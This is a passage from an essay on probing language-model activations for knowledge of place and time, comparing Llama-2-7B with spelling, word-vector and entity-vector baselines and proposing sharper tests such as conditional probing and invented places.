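On world places and historical figures, spelling does at least as well as any of the averaged word vectors, which score 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on people. The comparison is inexact because the spelling scores cover every test name and the best predictor may have been nonlinear. Even so, if spelling and the labels of some 30,000 other names are enough for a score of 0.61 on places, the lower scores of GloVe and fastText are not good evidence that those vectors learned geography from text.

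The entity vectors avoid this problem because no two places share one, so a probe can't learn a fragment of one name and reuse it on another. If each place had a random vector, the score on held-out places would be about 0. The score of 0.79 must therefore come from training the vectors on Wikipedia's text and links. It supports the argument from word associations much better than the averaged word vectors do.

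Llama-2-7B's lead over spelling might also look larger if measured by description length, which accounts for how many labels a probe needs. On ELMo's first layer above the embeddings, Voita and Titov got fairly similar accuracies for parts of speech (97.5%) and for arbitrary labels attached to words (91.9%), but the parts of speech took 96,000 bits to encode and the arbitrary labels took 515,000.

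### Why subtracting the scores isn't enough

Both ratios use two separate scores, so neither shows whether the model and the baseline succeed on the same part of the variance. Suppose that latitude is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance, and that a probe can read each part perfectly if the representation contains it. The baseline contains only the first part and scores 1/3. Here are three possible models:

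| The model contains | Model's R² | Margin | R² of both together | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first and second parts | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| the second and third parts | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| the second part only | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first two models have the same margin, but the second adds twice as much to what the baseline provides. The third has no margin but adds as much as the first.

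Hewitt and colleagues give an even more extreme case. A representation might encode part of speech only for words where it is ambiguous, such as "run". This representation would contain exactly the information missing from a baseline that only identifies the word, but it would score below that baseline because most words are unambiguous.

Their remedy is conditional probing, which gives the baseline to both probes. In terms of a probe's performance on held-out items, the formula is

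gain = Perf([B; A]) − Perf([B; 0])

[B; A] is the baseline vector B and the activation A joined end to end, and the zeros keep the second probe's input the same length. The comparison measures only what the activation adds to B, so the result is no lower if the activation lacks something that B already supplies.

In the formal version, performance is the negative of the uncertainty about the target Y that remains, given an input R, for the best probe in an allowed family V, such as all linear ones:

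H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(Y | R)

The restriction to a family is essential because ordinary information theory allows unlimited computation, and by that standard an activation can't contain more information about a place than the name it came from. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the plain text but is of no use to a reader without the key. A linear probe given only the name is like that reader.

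For a continuous target, the formula becomes very simple. *How High Is 0.6?* lets the probe predict a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 1/2. The negative logarithm is then the squared error plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. Dividing by the variance of the target gives

gain = R²(B and A together) − R²(B)

Controlling for a baseline can change how two layers compare. When Hewitt and colleagues probed each ELMo layer on its own for coarse part of speech, the second layer came out 0.04 bits behind the first. The gap fell to 0.02 bits when both probes also received the word embeddings, so half of the apparent loss was information that the embeddings already supplied.

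### What the joint probe shows for Llama-2

In Barenholtz's joint probe, adding static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01. Llama-2-7B is therefore like the first model in the example, which contains everything the baseline does, so subtracting the baseline's R² from the model's gives the right answer here. The activations add about 0.41 to GloVe's R² for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death.

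But the result doesn't help to decide between a map and word associations. Static vectors would have nothing to add whether the activations contained every place's exact coordinates or only a richer set of associations, so both accounts predict the 0.01. The result also covers only what a linear probe can use.

The same test would be more informative with entity vectors, but Barenholtz doesn't report it for them. They score almost the same as Llama-2-7B on year of death, which doesn't show whether the two contain the same information. If a probe on both together still scored about 0.82, they would contain much the same information about dates. If it scored 0.90, each would contain information about people that the other lacks, and it would be wrong to say that entity vectors account for the language model's success.

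A gain of zero also applies only to the target as the researcher defined it. For example, researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, and probed it for the state of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* gives a baseline the position of every disc and who played it, but not the flips. When the target is whether a square is black, white or empty, adding the model's activations to this baseline changes a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001. When the target is whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, adding the activations raises accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99. A researcher who tried only the first target would have concluded that the network doesn't track flips in any form a linear probe can read.

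The choice of target could matter for longitude too, because a probe that predicts positions on a globe might show a gain where one that predicts degrees does not.

Gains on different datasets aren't directly comparable either. *How High Is 0.6?* trained small transformers to estimate an effect by combining several noisy studies, then tested them on studies with much more sampling noise. The activations' gain over a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest gain the data allowed also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still provided about 95% of the possible gain. A smaller gain for obscure villages than for capitals could likewise mean only that the villages' names reveal less about where they are.

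### Which conclusion needs which test

Barenholtz lists five differences between static vectors and language models that his comparison can't separate: the amount of text, the training objective, the architecture, the use of context and the length of the vectors. A margin over GloVe is therefore poor evidence that any one of them is responsible. The average input embedding shares the model's training text and vector length, so a margin over it is much stronger evidence about what the layers contribute.

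| Conclusion about Llama-2-7B | Test it needs | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| It learned the information in training | Beat an untrained copy and a predictor that sees only spelling or tokens | Clearly beats spelling on world places and figures, but not in New York City; no untrained run found |
| Its layers produce the information in context | Beat the average input embedding, and random layers on top of trained embeddings | Beats the average by 0.32 on places and 0.26 on year of death; random layers untested |
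| It has more than fixed word associations | Beat static vectors trained on the same text | Beats the available vectors, none of which share its text |
| It has more than knowledge of which entity is meant | Beat entity vectors on names with one meaning | 0.11 ahead on places and level on year of death, with ambiguous names included |
| Its representation is map-like | Place unseen countries, order places inside a country, and reproduce distances between places | Partial success on the first two; distances untested against a baseline |
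| It uses the representation | Change the activation and observe the answer | Edits change stated dates; the evidence for places is thinner |

In the last row, no baseline can replace an intervention, because a network can encode information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the judgment, and others on an equal amount of ordinary data. They then probed all the networks for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. Depending on the architecture, the probes reached 78% to 83% accuracy on the networks trained only on the past tense and 80% to 83% on the others. The networks started from GloVe vectors, which already contain information about tense, and evidently kept it.

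These were small, older networks, and location is probably more useful to a language model than tense was to them, because the words that follow a place name depend on where the place is. That is a reason to expect the model to use location, but the probe's score doesn't strengthen it. In their study of Manhattan taxi rides, Beckmann and colleagues note that their near-perfect R² for coordinates doesn't show that the model uses them, and they base the claim that it does on a separate experiment.

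### Explained away, or present in simpler models too

Researchers disagree about what follows when a simple baseline scores nearly as well as the model. Barenholtz treats the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's success once somebody has supplied the right entity. Karkada and colleagues start from very similar findings but think that word vectors and language models share the same geometry of places and dates, and that models trained only on text develop "a form of perceptual grounding".

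Much of this is a disagreement about two different questions. One is how strongly a high score favours a map over mere associations, which depends on the ratio

P(high score | map) / P(high score | associations only)

If associations alone rarely produced a high score, the likelihood ratio would be large and the score would be strong evidence for a map. But entity vectors score 0.79, which shows that associations can produce a high score and brings the ratio closer to 1. "Explaining away" the score here means only that it provides little evidence for or against a map.

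The ratio also assumes that the two hypotheses exclude each other. Under Karkada and colleagues' theory they don't, because a set of associations that follows the distances between places is a coarse map. Probe scores can't settle the second question, which is whether such a set of associations should be called a map.

The conclusion a margin supports depends on the baseline. Letter sequences contain no information about where anything is until the probe learns it from the labels, so it would be absurd to say that they have a map too. The score a spelling baseline achieves is therefore a good reason to discount the model's raw score by that amount. Entity vectors learned something about location before anyone fitted a probe, so it is quite reasonable to say that they also have a map.

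Karkada and colleagues also say that representations matter because a model exploits their structure when it computes. This distinguishes language models from word vectors better than the size of a margin does. GloVe is a table of word vectors, so it couldn't use even a perfect layout of places. A language model could contain the same layout and use it to judge which of two cities is further north. However, the examples Karkada and colleagues cite are analogies, arithmetic and line breaks, so it remains to be shown that models use geographic structure this way.

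### Tests that could settle more of it

The most useful missing baseline is a set of static vectors trained on the language model's own text. Pythia suits this better than Llama-2 because outside researchers have worked with its training text. Godey and colleagues, for example, counted mentions of countries in it. Averaged word vectors trained on that text could be compared with Pythia-2.8B, which scores 0.76 for latitude and 0.79 for longitude. If the word vectors' scores stayed near 0.6, the choice of text could no longer plausibly explain the gap. Entity vectors would be harder to make, because ordinary text has no links showing which Dallas County a writer means, and somebody would have to add them.

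Researchers also need to compare the baselines with larger and newer models. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, the R² for historical figures rises by only 0.05, but the share of the spelling baseline's error that the model removes rises from 46% to 58%. A model with an R² of 0.95 would remove nearly 90% of that error. Barenholtz accepts that much larger models may contain more than coarse sorting and says researchers should run the baseline against them.

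Behavioural tests of newer models don't settle this. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether 14 models, most of them from 2025, can match GPS coordinates to places. GPT-5.1 gets 81.1% of countries and 12.9% of cities right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 96.5% and 23.0%. Coarse sorting could produce this gap, but so could a slightly imprecise map, because a city is a much smaller target than a country. *GPSBench* also reports that accuracy changes little when noise is added to the coordinates, and takes this as a sign of real geographic knowledge instead of memorized strings. But small amounts of noise leave the leading digits mostly intact, so a predictor that relied only on which digits go with which country would be just as stable. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5.1, but they can probe Qwen3-235B, an open model that scores 86.5% on countries and 2.8% on cities in the same test.

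The sharpest tests would use items whose true location or date conflicts with their associations, as Barenholtz proposes. French Guiana lies about 4° north of the equator, but people write about it with the vocabulary of the French state. Theodor Mommsen died in 1903, and most of what people write about him concerns ancient Rome. For such items one can measure how far the associations pull the model's prediction away from the truth:

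pull = (ŷ_M − y) / (ŷ_S − y)

The pull is (ŷ_M − y)/(ŷ_S − y), where y is the true value, ŷ_M is the prediction from the language model and ŷ_S is the prediction from static vectors. French Guiana lies at about 4° north, so if static vectors put it at 40° and the language model puts it at 13°, the pull is 9/36, or 0.25. A value near 1 would mean that the language model's prediction has about the same error as the one based on the associations in static vectors. Every ridge probe also shifts its predictions towards the average place, so the test needs a comparison group of places whose associations agree with their location.

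Invented places would allow tighter control. For example, "a town near Dakar, founded by settlers from York" and "a town near York, founded by settlers from Dakar" contain the same words, so an average of static vectors must give both towns the same latitude, although they should be about 39° apart. A language model that gave them different latitudes would have to be using word order, though it might just be looking up the city that follows "near".

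Other descriptions would rule that out too. A village 500 km due north of Dakar should be at about 19° north, and the description names no place at that latitude. If a probe trained on ordinary place names predicted 19° for this village, and was right about many others like it in all directions, the model would be working out positions it had never read about, which is much closer to what people do with a map. If the prediction stayed at Dakar's 15°, the activations would contain the position of a known city but no sign that the model had accounted for the 500 km.
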